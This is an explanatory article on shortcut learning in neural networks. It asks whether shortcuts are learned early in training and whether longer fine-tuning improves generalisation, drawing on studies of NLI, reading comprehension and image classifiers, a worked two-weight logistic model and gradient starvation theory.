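# Early learning of shortcuts and the effect of longer fine-tuning on generalisation

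## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network solves a task by using an easy regularity in its training data that has little to do with the task itself. The network does well on new data of the same kind but fails once the regularity no longer holds. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder conditions, and they regard many of deep learning's problems as symptoms of shortcut learning.

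The first claim is that networks learn shortcuts early in training, before they learn what the task is about. The second is that longer training makes networks generalise better. Experiments support each claim, but it is less clear whether the two are compatible. That depends largely on what "longer" and "better" mean.

### A classifier that looks for shared words

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) considers a classifier that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This classifier is right that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

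Word overlap is the **shortcut**, a feature that predicts the label on most training examples but is not what the task is about, so it fails when the data change. The **core feature** determines the right answer in every setting of interest; here, it is who did what to whom. A **counterexample**, also called a minority or bias-conflicting example, is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

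Counterexamples can be very scarce. In MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs that crowd workers helped to write, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. The 261 are also weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"). A network can get those right with a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears.

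McCoy and colleagues trained four networks on MNLI. One was BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of general text. **Fine-tuning** is further training of such a pretrained model on a narrower dataset, and an **epoch** is one pass over the whole training set. All four networks scored well on ordinary MNLI test pairs. The researchers then tested them on HANS, 30,000 pairs they generated from templates to expose the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The networks answered "entailment" almost every time. On the pairs where that answer is wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing, and BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object.

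The effect of fine-tuning on a network depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Classifiers and language models are usually trained with **cross-entropy loss**, which is −log *p* for an example whose correct label the network gives probability *p*. Training on the example raises the correct label's score, and the gradient with respect to that score has size 1 − *p*. This is 0.5 when *p* = 0.5 but only 0.01 when *p* = 0.99. An example's **margin** is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, which can be measured as the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. With two labels and a margin of *m*, the gradient has size 1/(1 + e^*m*), so examples with a large margin have almost no further influence on the network.

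### Where the two claims come from

Du, He and colleagues (2022) make both claims in the fine-tuning section of their review article, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. They write that models usually pick up shortcuts, which they call "non-robust" features, early in training because these are easy to learn. In their reading comprehension example, models learned the shortcut in the first few training iterations, and this influenced how the models went on to explore more robust features. They then write that longer fine-tuning "could lead to better generalization" and, in the next sentence, that a larger number of epochs "will dramatically improve" it. The second statement is stronger than the first, and they support it with a single citation.

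For the early learning of shortcuts, the review cites *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, in which Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on mixtures of questions with and without a shortcut solution. For longer fine-tuning, it cites *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, in which Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and similar models for 20 epochs instead of the typical three or four. Both studies support the claims, but with conditions that the review leaves out. Lai and colleagues found that models learned shortcuts rapidly in the first few epochs, which is much longer than a few iterations, and that what happened afterwards depended on the share of shortcut questions in the training data. Tu and colleagues found a gain on test sets built against the shortcut, with no matching gain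 on ordinary test data, and they attribute it to counterexamples in the training set.

The review has "large language models" in its title, but Du and colleagues concentrate on models that typically have fewer than a billion parameters. The two BERT models that Tu and colleagues used have 110 million and 340 million. Du and colleagues discuss much larger models such as GPT-3 mainly in a separate section on prompting, which involves no further training. Neither claim, as the review states it, is based on evidence about the models that developers now fine-tune to reason at length.

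In work on those newer models, **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** means fine-tuning a language model to reproduce given answers token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss is still cross-entropy, now summed over the tokens of the answer: −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *x* is the question and *y*ₜ is the next token of the given answer. A **long chain of thought** is extended written reasoning that comes before the final result in an answer. Nobody has labelled the shortcuts in training data of this kind the way McCoy and colleagues labelled word overlap, so the older findings do not necessarily apply to these models.

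### Why the claims pull against each other

Taken literally, the claims do not conflict, because a network could learn the shortcut in its first epoch and the core feature in its eighth. The difficulty is that both the review and Lai and colleagues also suggest that the early shortcut affects what the network can learn later.

Once a network has fitted the shortcut, nearly all its training examples have *p* close to 1 and change its weights very little. The counterexamples still change the weights substantially, so one might hope that training for more epochs would mostly improve the fit to them and that the network would stop relying on the shortcut.

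One can also draw the opposite conclusion, that longer training need not teach a network the core feature. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 on each of the 261 counterexamples in MNLI. Each then has a loss of about 4.6, but together they add only 0.003 to the average loss over the full training set. McCoy and colleagues argue that a loss function does little to make a model learn the harder rule when heuristics often produce correct outputs. Lai and colleagues offer a similar guess, that the few questions left unsolved may not be enough to make a model learn sophisticated solutions. A network can also remove the small remaining loss without the core feature, by memorising the exceptions one at a time or by adding another shortcut, such as the one about negation. Once it has done so, more training has no errors left to correct.

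Both predictions follow from the fact that examples stop changing the network's weights once it has fitted them. The network seems able to generalise better than it does. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, about 8% of its original size, the retrained networks generally did very well on HANS. The exception was a network that ignores word order, which failed where order matters. Because this experiment changed the data, it doesn't show whether longer training on the original data would have had any such effect.

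### What "longer" can mean

Tu and colleagues use longer training to mean more epochs over the same examples. A network could also train for more steps on new examples. These interventions differ because repetition gives a network more chances to fit or memorise the counterexamples it already has, while new data may add new ones.

To separate the two, a study can fix the **update budget**, the total amount of training allowed, and vary the number of distinct examples and how often each is repeated. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, count the budget in gradient updates and process one example per update. A budget of 51,200 updates therefore allows one epoch on 51,200 examples or 32 epochs on 1,600. The two runs are equally long in updates, but the second is 32 times longer in epochs.

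Training runs with the same number of updates can process different amounts of data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three runs of 640 updates each. The first makes eight passes over about 20,000 examples in batches of 256, the second makes eight passes over 2,500 examples in batches of 32, and the third makes one pass over the 20,000 examples in batches of 32. The first run therefore processes eight times as much data as either of the others. A clean comparison of repetition with fresh data has to use the second and third runs, as Ren and colleagues do.

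The **learning-rate schedule** sets how the size of each update changes during training. Many studies use a cosine schedule, which starts high and falls smoothly towards zero at the planned end of the run. Lengthening the run stretches the whole curve. After the first epoch of an eight-epoch run, the learning rate is still at about 96% of its peak (leaving aside any warm-up), whereas in a one-epoch run it has already fallen to zero. The two networks therefore differ at that point, even though they have seen the same data the same number of times. Kopiczko and colleagues avoid one form of this confusion by training every configuration separately, each with its own schedule, but their comparisons are between finished runs and do not trace how one network changes over time. A finding that "eight epochs beat one" may therefore reflect extra passes, a gentler decline in the learning rate, or both.

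### What "better generalisation" can mean

**In-distribution accuracy** is accuracy on held-out examples drawn from the same source as the training data. For the sentence-pair classifier, these are ordinary MNLI pairs. The shortcut works about as often on them as it did in training, so a network can score well without using the core feature.

**Challenge-set accuracy** is accuracy on a test set built so that the shortcut fails. Published figures need careful reading because HANS and some similar sets also include pairs on which the shortcut succeeds. These pairs make up half of HANS, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing. If overall accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while accuracy stays at 100% on the half where the shortcut succeeds, accuracy on the other half has risen from 0% to 20%.

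*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides data from the original source into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. **Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest accuracy in any of these groups. For MNLI, the shortcut is the presence of a negation word, which with three labels makes six groups. A BERT model that fitted its training data almost perfectly reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% in its worst group. Unlike HANS, this measure uses no artificial sentences, but someone must identify the shortcut in advance. The smallest group can also be tiny. In the paper's version of MNLI, it had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

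**Out-of-domain accuracy** is accuracy on a different kind of task from the one trained on. Ren and colleagues fine-tune on mathematics and then test on programming and science questions. A model can score low without using a shortcut, because it may have lost an ability it had before fine-tuning or failed to gain one. Ren and colleagues point out that many published comparisons cover only the loss of existing abilities.

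The measures can move in different directions within one run. In an example with invented figures, a language model is trained to answer entailment questions and tested after three epochs and again after ten. The in-distribution test has 1,000 sentence pairs. The words overlap in 350 of them, and the correct answer is "entailment" for 320 of those and something else for the other 30.

| Measure | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
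|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy (all 1,000 pairs) | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy (the 30 pairs on which overlap misleads) | 20% | 60% |
| Challenge-set accuracy (template pairs, overlap always misleads) | 10% | 45% |
| Out-of-domain accuracy (arithmetic questions) | 55% | 47% |

By the second test, the model relies less on overlap. It gets 12 more of the 30 misleading pairs right and 16 fewer of the 320 straightforward ones, and nothing else on the in-distribution test changes. Its average accuracy therefore falls by 0.4 points, while its worst-group accuracy triples. It also gets worse at arithmetic, which it is no longer trained on. Longer training improved generalisation according to two of the rows, but not according to the last.

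In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), in-domain performance consistently peaked after more fine-tuning than out-of-domain performance did.

Challenge-set accuracy can also vary widely by chance between runs of the same length. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, always for three epochs, and varied only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A large gap in challenge-set accuracy between a single three-epoch run and a single ten-epoch run could therefore be due entirely to chance, not the length of training.

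## Experiments showing that shortcuts are learned first

To establish that a network learns a shortcut before the core feature, an experiment has to show which feature the network is using at different points in training. In-distribution accuracy can't show this. Seeing accuracy rise first on the examples that the shortcut solves is better evidence, but those examples may be easier for some unrelated reason.

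### The same question with and without a shortcut

Lai and colleagues made two versions of each question, starting from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. The network can answer one version using a shortcut, but must recognise a paraphrase to answer the other, called the "challenging" version. The two versions have nearly the same topic and style.

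One of their two datasets targets a shortcut based on the question word: answering any "who" question with a person's name. The researchers kept questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They threw out any question that still shared more than 25% of its content words with the sentence containing the answer. In one example, the passage describes both Beyoncé and Lisa, so the network has to match the reworded question to the right description. Deleting the sentence about Lisa gives the shortcut version, where Beyoncé is the only person left.

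The other dataset targets word overlap. In the challenging version, the passage contains only a paraphrase of the sentence that answers the question. In the shortcut version, it also contains the original sentence, which shares at least 75% of the question's content words. When Lai and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 30 of the 36 answerable challenging questions required the paraphrase.

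The first experiment tested how hard the shortcut and challenging versions of the questions are to fit separately. BERT was fine-tuned either on 1,000 shortcut questions or on the challenging versions of the same questions, and its F1 score was measured on those training questions. (F1 gives partial credit when the predicted phrase overlaps with the correct one.) On the question-word dataset, BERT reached 90% F1 after about 250 steps on the shortcut questions and 350 on the challenging ones, or 1.5 and 2.1 epochs at six questions per step. The sample was kept small because BERT learned the full datasets in only an epoch or two, which made the comparison unclear.

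They also tested how much of the network each version requires. They fixed training at 400 steps and hid part of BERT's last hidden layer from the component that picks the answer. BERT reached 91% F1 on the shortcut questions with 96 visible units, but needed 384 on the challenging ones. For example, one question asks where the president of Brazil lives. When the passage contained only one place name, BERT found the answer with 48 visible units. When the passage contained two, it chose the wrong one until the whole layer was visible.

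These tests show that the shortcut questions are easier to fit. They don't show the order in which a single network learns both skills, because each network trained on only one kind of question. Deleting sentences also shortens the passage, which could make the answer easier to find even without the question-word rule.

### Training on both kinds of question at once

To study the order of learning, Lai and colleagues trained networks on mixtures with 10% or 90% shortcut questions. They tested each network repeatedly on both versions of the test questions and tracked the gap between the two F1 scores. They used BERT and BiDAF, an older reading comprehension network with 5 million parameters.

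The gap rose steeply at the start in every setting. BiDAF's score on the shortcut version of the question-word dataset climbed quickly over the first 300 steps (about one and a half epochs). With 10% shortcut questions in training, the gap peaked at 0.27 and then fell to 0.24, as the score on challenging questions rose above 60%. With 90%, the gap stayed high over the next 800 steps, as the score on shortcut questions held at about 85% and the score on challenging questions hardly moved. This is consistent with gradient starvation, in which examples that a network has fitted through one feature leave too little gradient for it to learn another.

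After its peak, the gap declined slightly in only three of the four settings with 10% shortcut questions and one of the four with 90%. A fall of 0.03 is also small compared with the gap that remains. Training on shortcut questions had a clearer effect on final scores. Averaged over five runs, BiDAF scored 69% on challenging questions when trained only on those, and 55% when 90% of its training questions had a shortcut.

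Lai and colleagues also report in an appendix that, on the question-word dataset, the gap stays wide even when the training data contain no shortcut questions. They suspect that the networks pick at random among the names of the right type. If a passage names two people, a network that does this will get every shortcut version right and half of the challenging versions, which gives a gap of 0.5. So one can't attribute the whole gap to the shortcut questions in training.

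To rule out guessing, the researchers replaced the names in the challenging passages with names of random types, so the answer to a "who" question might be "America". Networks trained only on these challenging questions did about equally well on the shortcut and challenging versions. The gap between the two versions still widened as the share of shortcut questions in training grew, which supports the main finding.

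The gap directly measures only when a network answers certain questions correctly. But the two versions differ mainly in whether the shortcut works, so an early rise is good evidence that the network is already using the shortcut. It is harder to tell when the network learns the core feature. BERT solved the shortcut version of one question after 380 steps and the challenging version after 630, but one question may not be representative.

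### Colour before shape

With artificial images, researchers can combine the shortcut and the core feature freely. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to decide whether a red or green handwritten digit is below 5, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit's class became dominant only later.

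Their measure of reliance on the shortcut compares pairs of images. When digit class is the core feature, their definition reduces to

shortcut bias = ½ [*P*(same prediction | same colour, different digit class) + *P*(different prediction | different colour, same digit class)].

A network scores 1 if it follows only colour and 0 if it follows only the digit's class. It scores 0.5 if it gives every image the same answer, so an intermediate score doesn't always mean that the network is using colour.

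Of the measures in this section, this one comes closest to showing when a network starts to use a feature, because it is based on what changes the prediction and not on how many answers are correct. It doesn't show when the network starts to learn the feature, since a network may have begun to represent the digit's shape while colour still decides its answers. Li and colleagues similarly say that the early capture of shortcuts doesn't mean a network is incapable of modelling the core feature.

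Training conditions also affected the balance between colour and shape. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label, and using smaller batches reduced that reliance.

Li and colleagues explain the later shift towards shape with a model from evolutionary game theory. They treat each training image as a player whose strategy is to push the network's weights mainly towards using colour or mainly towards using shape. The player's payoff is the drop in that image's loss after an update, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more images. Under their assumptions, training eventually favours the shortcut if each step uses the whole dataset, and the core feature if each step uses a small random batch.

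The model assumes that separate subnetworks for colour and shape have already formed, so it is a theory of what happens after the early phase. It also uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. The study cannot establish that shortcuts in general are learned first, because Li and colleagues explicitly restrict their analysis to those that typically emerge early.

### Comparing explanations from two points in training

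Natural sentences are harder to recombine than coloured digits. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, comparing the words a network relies on after its first epoch with those it relies on at the end of training.

To measure a word's importance, they used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an all-zero input and moves in small steps (50 in this study) towards the real one. Along the way, it averages the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the input. Multiplying this average by the total change in the input, and taking the length of the result for each word, gives one importance score per word. Let *g*₁(*x*ᵢ) be the list of scores for example *x*ᵢ after the first epoch and *g*(*x*ᵢ) the list for the final network. The snapshot measure is then

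*v*ᵢ = cos(*g*₁(*x*ᵢ), *g*(*x*ᵢ)) if both networks predict the same label, and *v*ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. Suppose the words of "he never left" have importance scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 after the first epoch. If the final scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, "never" still dominates and *v* is 0.98. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, the network has shifted to the other words and *v* is 0.52. (These figures are invented.)

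Du and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the example has a shortcut. But a high value only shows that early in training the network already relied on the same words as it did later. A core feature learned in the first epoch would also produce a high value.

They therefore add a second score, which depends on whether either of the two most important words is strongly associated with a label in the training data. They measure the association between a word *w* and a label *y* by *p*(*w*, *y*) · log(*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)), and count the top 5% of words as strongly associated. In 51.3% of MNLI training examples, at least one of the two most important words was in this top 5%. Many of the words in the top 5% are very common or are punctuation marks, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they occur anyway.

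The timing of Du and colleagues' early snapshot is also a problem. They took it after the first full epoch, during which they kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed and trained only the classification layers on top. The snapshot therefore shows what a new classifier can extract from BERT before BERT itself is fine-tuned. It also comes too late to support their claim that networks pick up shortcuts in the "very early few iterations".

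In another experiment, on learning within the first epoch, they used the combined score to split the MNLI training set into a shortcut half and a hard half. They trained on one half and then the other, checking accuracy on ordinary validation data ten times. When the shortcut half came first, accuracy rose over the first five checks and then fell during training on the hard half. They infer that a network also learns the shortcut examples first in normal training. This doesn't follow, because they chose the order in this experiment. The split also depends partly on what the network had learned by the end of the first epoch of an earlier run, so the shortcut half tends to contain examples on which the network settles quickly.

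The scores do contain some information about shortcuts. Du and colleagues used them to train new networks, giving high-scoring examples less confident target labels. With the snapshot measure alone, accuracy on a harder set of MNLI pairs rose from 75.4% to 76.5%. When they randomly reassigned the combined scores among the examples, it fell to 73.7%. The results on HANS are less convincing, because the snapshot measure raised overall accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, but randomly reassigned scores raised it almost as much, to 55.3%. Most of the gain on HANS apparently did not come from identifying the right examples.

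### Measuring how deep a network has to look

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use a measure called prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced in 2021. At each layer, the method finds the training images whose representations are closest to that of a given image and predicts the label from those neighbours. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes:

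PD(*x*) = min { *k* : *f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) for all *i* > *k* },

where *f*ₖ(*x*) is the prediction from the neighbours at layer *k*. An image with a low prediction depth is easy for that network. In one test, the researchers added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, and the patch's position gave away the character. The mean depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network they trained on these images then scored about 8% on images without the patch, slightly worse than guessing among the ten characters.

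Murali and colleagues claim that a feature like the patch does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. To test this, they placed one image above another, with the shortcut on top and the core feature below. Both images predicted the label perfectly in training. They measured the difficulty of each kind of image by its mean prediction depth. After training, they blanked out the top image and tested whether the network could still classify the bottom one.

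| Shortcut image (mean depth) | Core image (mean depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, white patch on one class (1.1) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.8% |

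The networks learned the core feature almost perfectly when the shortcut was harder than the core feature, but did no better than guessing when the shortcut was much easier. The features in the last pair are closer in difficulty, and the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues report that different random starting weights led the network to rely on different features. So networks do not always rely on the easier feature when the difference in difficulty is small.

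Their claim is also partly true by definition, because they formally call a feature harmful if breaking its link with the label would make the label harder for the network to predict. The experiment with paired images provides the empirical support. Under this definition, whether a feature is harmful depends on the network. For example, if a white patch on the left marks even digits and a patch on the right marks odd ones, an ordinary network can use this shortcut, but one that ignores position can't.

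Depth describes a position in the network. To relate it to time in training, Murali and colleagues rely on earlier findings that networks learn easy features sooner. They also recompute the depths after each epoch for a network learning to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain is a shortcut. After the first epoch, groups of images already had depths of around 4 and 40, and these groups stayed about the same size for the rest of training. Other images had no clear depth at first because their neighbours' labels were too evenly split, and many of them later joined a group at layer 88.

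Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to chest drains and other irrelevant marks. The network also separated patients from healthy people better when the patients had a drain. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without.

Prediction depth thus shows which examples a network can classify early and with few layers. It doesn't identify the feature the network uses, and an obvious case of the disease could also have a low depth. But it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know the shortcut in advance, as do methods that use a network's early errors to find counterexamples.

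### A shortcut that comes late

Most of these experiments compare one shortcut with one core feature. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compare several shortcuts with each other. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, which share an architecture but differ in pretraining, on questions that every one of the shortcuts could solve. During training, they tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve.

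One study examined three shortcuts for answering questions whose answer is a phrase in a passage. A model could look in the first sentence, look in the sentence most similar to the question, or choose the only name of the right type. Throughout training, the models scored highest on test questions that only the first-sentence shortcut could solve, and these scores rose sharply in the first several hundred steps. The models also scored higher when one of the other two shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the shortcuts.

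Models trained on multiple-choice questions used two shortcuts. Early in training, they relied more on word overlap, choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question. By the end, they relied more on a particular word that often appears in correct options, such as "and" in one of the datasets.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models need hundreds of steps to detect a correlation specific to one dataset, whereas pretrained language models may already be able to recognise overlap. If so, the order of learning depends partly on what a model can do before fine-tuning. The result also shows that a shortcut can gain influence late. In that case, stopping earlier would leave the model less dependent on it.

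The easiest shortcut to learn may not be the one a model learns first. Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each shortcut is by estimating its description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the correct answers with the model's help. They trained a model on a small portion of the data, added up −log₂ *p* for the next portion, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct answer, then retrained it on all the data so far and repeated the process through the rest of the dataset. On the multiple-choice dataset RACE, the description length for BERT was 0.52 kilobits when only the particular word worked as a shortcut and 4.16 kilobits when only overlap did. The word was much easier to learn by this measure, but the models used overlap first.

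Finally, Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of fixed size to find the share at which BERT scored equally well on questions that a shortcut solves and questions that it doesn't. This share was 70% for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the particular word and 90% for overlap in multiple-choice questions. For the other two shortcuts in passage questions, a gap between the two scores persisted at almost every share. A possible reason is that the questions these shortcuts solve would be easier even for a model that understood them, as when a question repeats the wording of its answer sentence.

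They conclude that the more readily a model learns a shortcut, the fewer counterexamples it needs to get equal scores on both kinds of question. In an earlier study of simple grammatical tasks, Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that shortcuts that were easier to extract required more counterexamples. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Lovering and colleagues looked for low error on the counterexamples, which equal scores don't guarantee. A model can also get equal scores by doing badly on both kinds of question.

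## Why the shortcut comes first and what further training does to it

The experiments so far show that networks often rely on a shortcut early in training, but they don't explain why or what happens to the shortcut afterwards. A model with only two weights also relies on the shortcut early, and it is small enough to track throughout training.

### A model with two weights

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The core feature equals *y* on every example. The shortcut equals 3*y* on 95% of examples and −3*y* on the other 5%, which are the counterexamples. Logistic regression multiplies the core feature by a weight *a* and the shortcut by a weight *b*, adds the products and predicts the sign of the sum. The margin is *a* + 3*b* on an ordinary example and *a* − 3*b* on a counterexample.

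Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the cross-entropy loss over the whole dataset. Write *g* = 1/(1 + e^(*a*+3*b*)) for the size of the gradient from an ordinary example and *h* = 1/(1 + e^(*a*−3*b*)) for its size on a counterexample. If *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights change at the rates

d*a*/d*t* = 0.95*g* + 0.05*h*

d*b*/d*t* = 3(0.95*g* − 0.05*h*).

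At the start, *g* and *h* are both 0.5, so the core weight grows at a rate of 0.5 and the shortcut weight at 1.35. The shortcut weight grows faster partly because the shortcut is numerically larger, so the same error changes its weight three times as much. The counterexamples reduce the shortcut weight's growth rate by only 0.075, from 1.425 to 1.35, because there are so few of them.

Solving the two equations numerically gives this path:

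| Time | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin on ordinary examples | Margin on counterexamples | Probability given to the right label on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.96 | −1.44 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 3.06 | −1.71 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 3.30 | −1.17 | 24% |
| 23 | 1.85 | 0.62 | 3.70 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 3.57 | 0.51 | 5.11 | 2.03 | 88% |
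| 1,000 | 6.05 | 0.49 | 7.52 | 4.57 | 99% |

The model almost immediately starts misclassifying every counterexample, and their margin keeps falling until about time 3. By then the ordinary examples have large margins and hardly change the weights any more. The shortcut weight peaks at 0.79 around time 5, when each counterexample has 19 times as much effect on it as each ordinary example, which offsets the counterexamples being 19 times rarer. At that point the counterexamples are 5% of the data but account for about two thirds of the loss. After that, their combined effect on the shortcut weight is larger than that of the ordinary examples, so the shortcut weight falls. The core weight keeps rising, and at about time 23 the model starts classifying the counterexamples correctly.

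In this model, longer training corrects the early mistake through the counterexamples. Accuracy would give little warning of the change, since it stays at 95% from the first step until time 23 and then jumps to 100%.

With a constant learning rate of 0.1, training reaches time 23 after about 230 steps. A cosine schedule with a peak of 0.1 averages half that rate, so it needs about 460 steps. A run of 300 steps would therefore correct the counterexamples under the constant rate but leave all of them wrong under the cosine schedule.

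The early errors also depend on how large the shortcut is. If the shortcut equalled *By* on ordinary examples and −*By* on counterexamples, the margin on counterexamples would start to change at a rate of 0.5 − 0.45*B*², which is negative only when *B* is above about 1.05. With *B* = 1, the model still gives the shortcut some weight but never misclassifies a counterexample. A correlation of 95% therefore makes this model fail on the counterexamples early on only if the shortcut is also at least slightly larger than the core feature.

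### The limit of very long training

The shortcut weight stops changing when 0.95*g* = 0.05*h*, which happens while it is still above zero. Late in training the margins are large, so *g* is close to e^−(*a*+3*b*) and *h* to e^−(*a*−3*b*). Setting 0.95e^−(*a*+3*b*) equal to 0.05e^−(*a*−3*b*) gives e^(6*b*) = 19, so *b* = ln(19)/6, or about 0.49. The core weight grows roughly like ln(0.44*t*) and has no upper limit.

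Only the shortcut's relative influence fades, and it fades very slowly. The shortcut's contribution to the score, 3*b*, is 43% of the core feature's contribution at time 100, 24% at time 1,000 and 11% at time 1,000,000. Halving the ratio requires squaring the training time.

The shortcut's remaining influence causes no errors on counterexamples like those in the training set, but it can cause errors if the shortcut takes more extreme values in later use. The model fails on any example where the shortcut is below −7*y* at time 100, or below about −12*y* at time 1,000.

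Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, stops even this slow improvement. Adding 0.005(*a*² + *b*²) to the loss makes the weights settle at about 2.65 and 0.51. From then on, the shortcut contributes 58% as much as the core feature, no matter how long training continues.

### The same model without counterexamples

Now let the shortcut equal 3*y* on every training example. The two weights grow at rates *g* and 3*g*, so they stay in the ratio 1 to 3. On a later example where the shortcut equals −3*y*, the model's margin is *a* − 9*a* = −8*a*, which is negative from the first step and grows more negative with further training.

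At time 23, when the original model is just beginning to label counterexamples correctly, this model assigns their correct labels a probability of about 1%. By time 1,000, that probability has fallen to 0.06%. Nothing in the training data could reverse this trend, so longer training only makes the model more confident in its mistake.

The comparison fits Lai and colleagues' finding that scores on challenging questions stalled when most of the training questions had a shortcut. The two-weight model may also explain why a short run with a few counterexamples can look like a run with none. The counterexamples can raise their own margin by at most 10 times their share of the data per unit of time, which is 0.5 at a share of 5% and 0.05 at a share of 0.5%.

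### Gradient starvation

The shortcut also slows learning of the core feature. If the model trained without counterexamples had no shortcut, its core weight would reach 6.9 by time 1,000. With the shortcut, it reaches only 0.92, because the shortcut produces large margins, which shrink the gradient toward zero.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a network with one hidden layer and found that it becomes confident sooner on inputs that are more frequent or larger. In their simplest case each class consists of a single repeated input, and the ratio of the times needed to reach a given accuracy is approximately

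*t*₂/*t*₁ ≈ (‖*x*₁‖/‖*x*₂‖) · *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁),

where *p*₁ is the share of the data in class 1 and ‖*x*‖ is the size of an input. If class 1 makes up three quarters of the data and its input is twice as large, the network learns it six times sooner. They also compared cross-entropy with the hinge loss, an alternative that keeps supplying strong gradients however close the network is to convergence. The hinge loss let the network solve the task much faster.

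Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the idea formally. They treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks that stay close to their starting weights. They build a matrix of how each weight affects the output on each training example, multiply each row by that example's label, and split the result into independent directions by singular value decomposition. Each direction is a "feature", and its singular value *s* is the feature's strength. The network's response *z* to a feature is the sum of the margins on all examples, each weighted by how much of the feature the example contains.

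Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ*/d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0,

where the star means that the response is measured at the optimum of training. In words, making feature *i* stronger leaves the finished network less responsive to feature *j*.

They prove in their second theorem that this happens whenever two features differ in strength and are coupled so that each example contains mostly one feature and a little of the other. The theorem also assumes two labels, weight decay and a network in the linear regime. To illustrate it, they fixed the weaker feature's strength at 2 and raised the other's from 2 to 6, which increased the response to the stronger feature and reduced the response to the weaker one.

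The definition refers to the optimum, and longer training only brings the network nearer to that optimum. A network that starves a feature in this sense will therefore not recover it by training longer.

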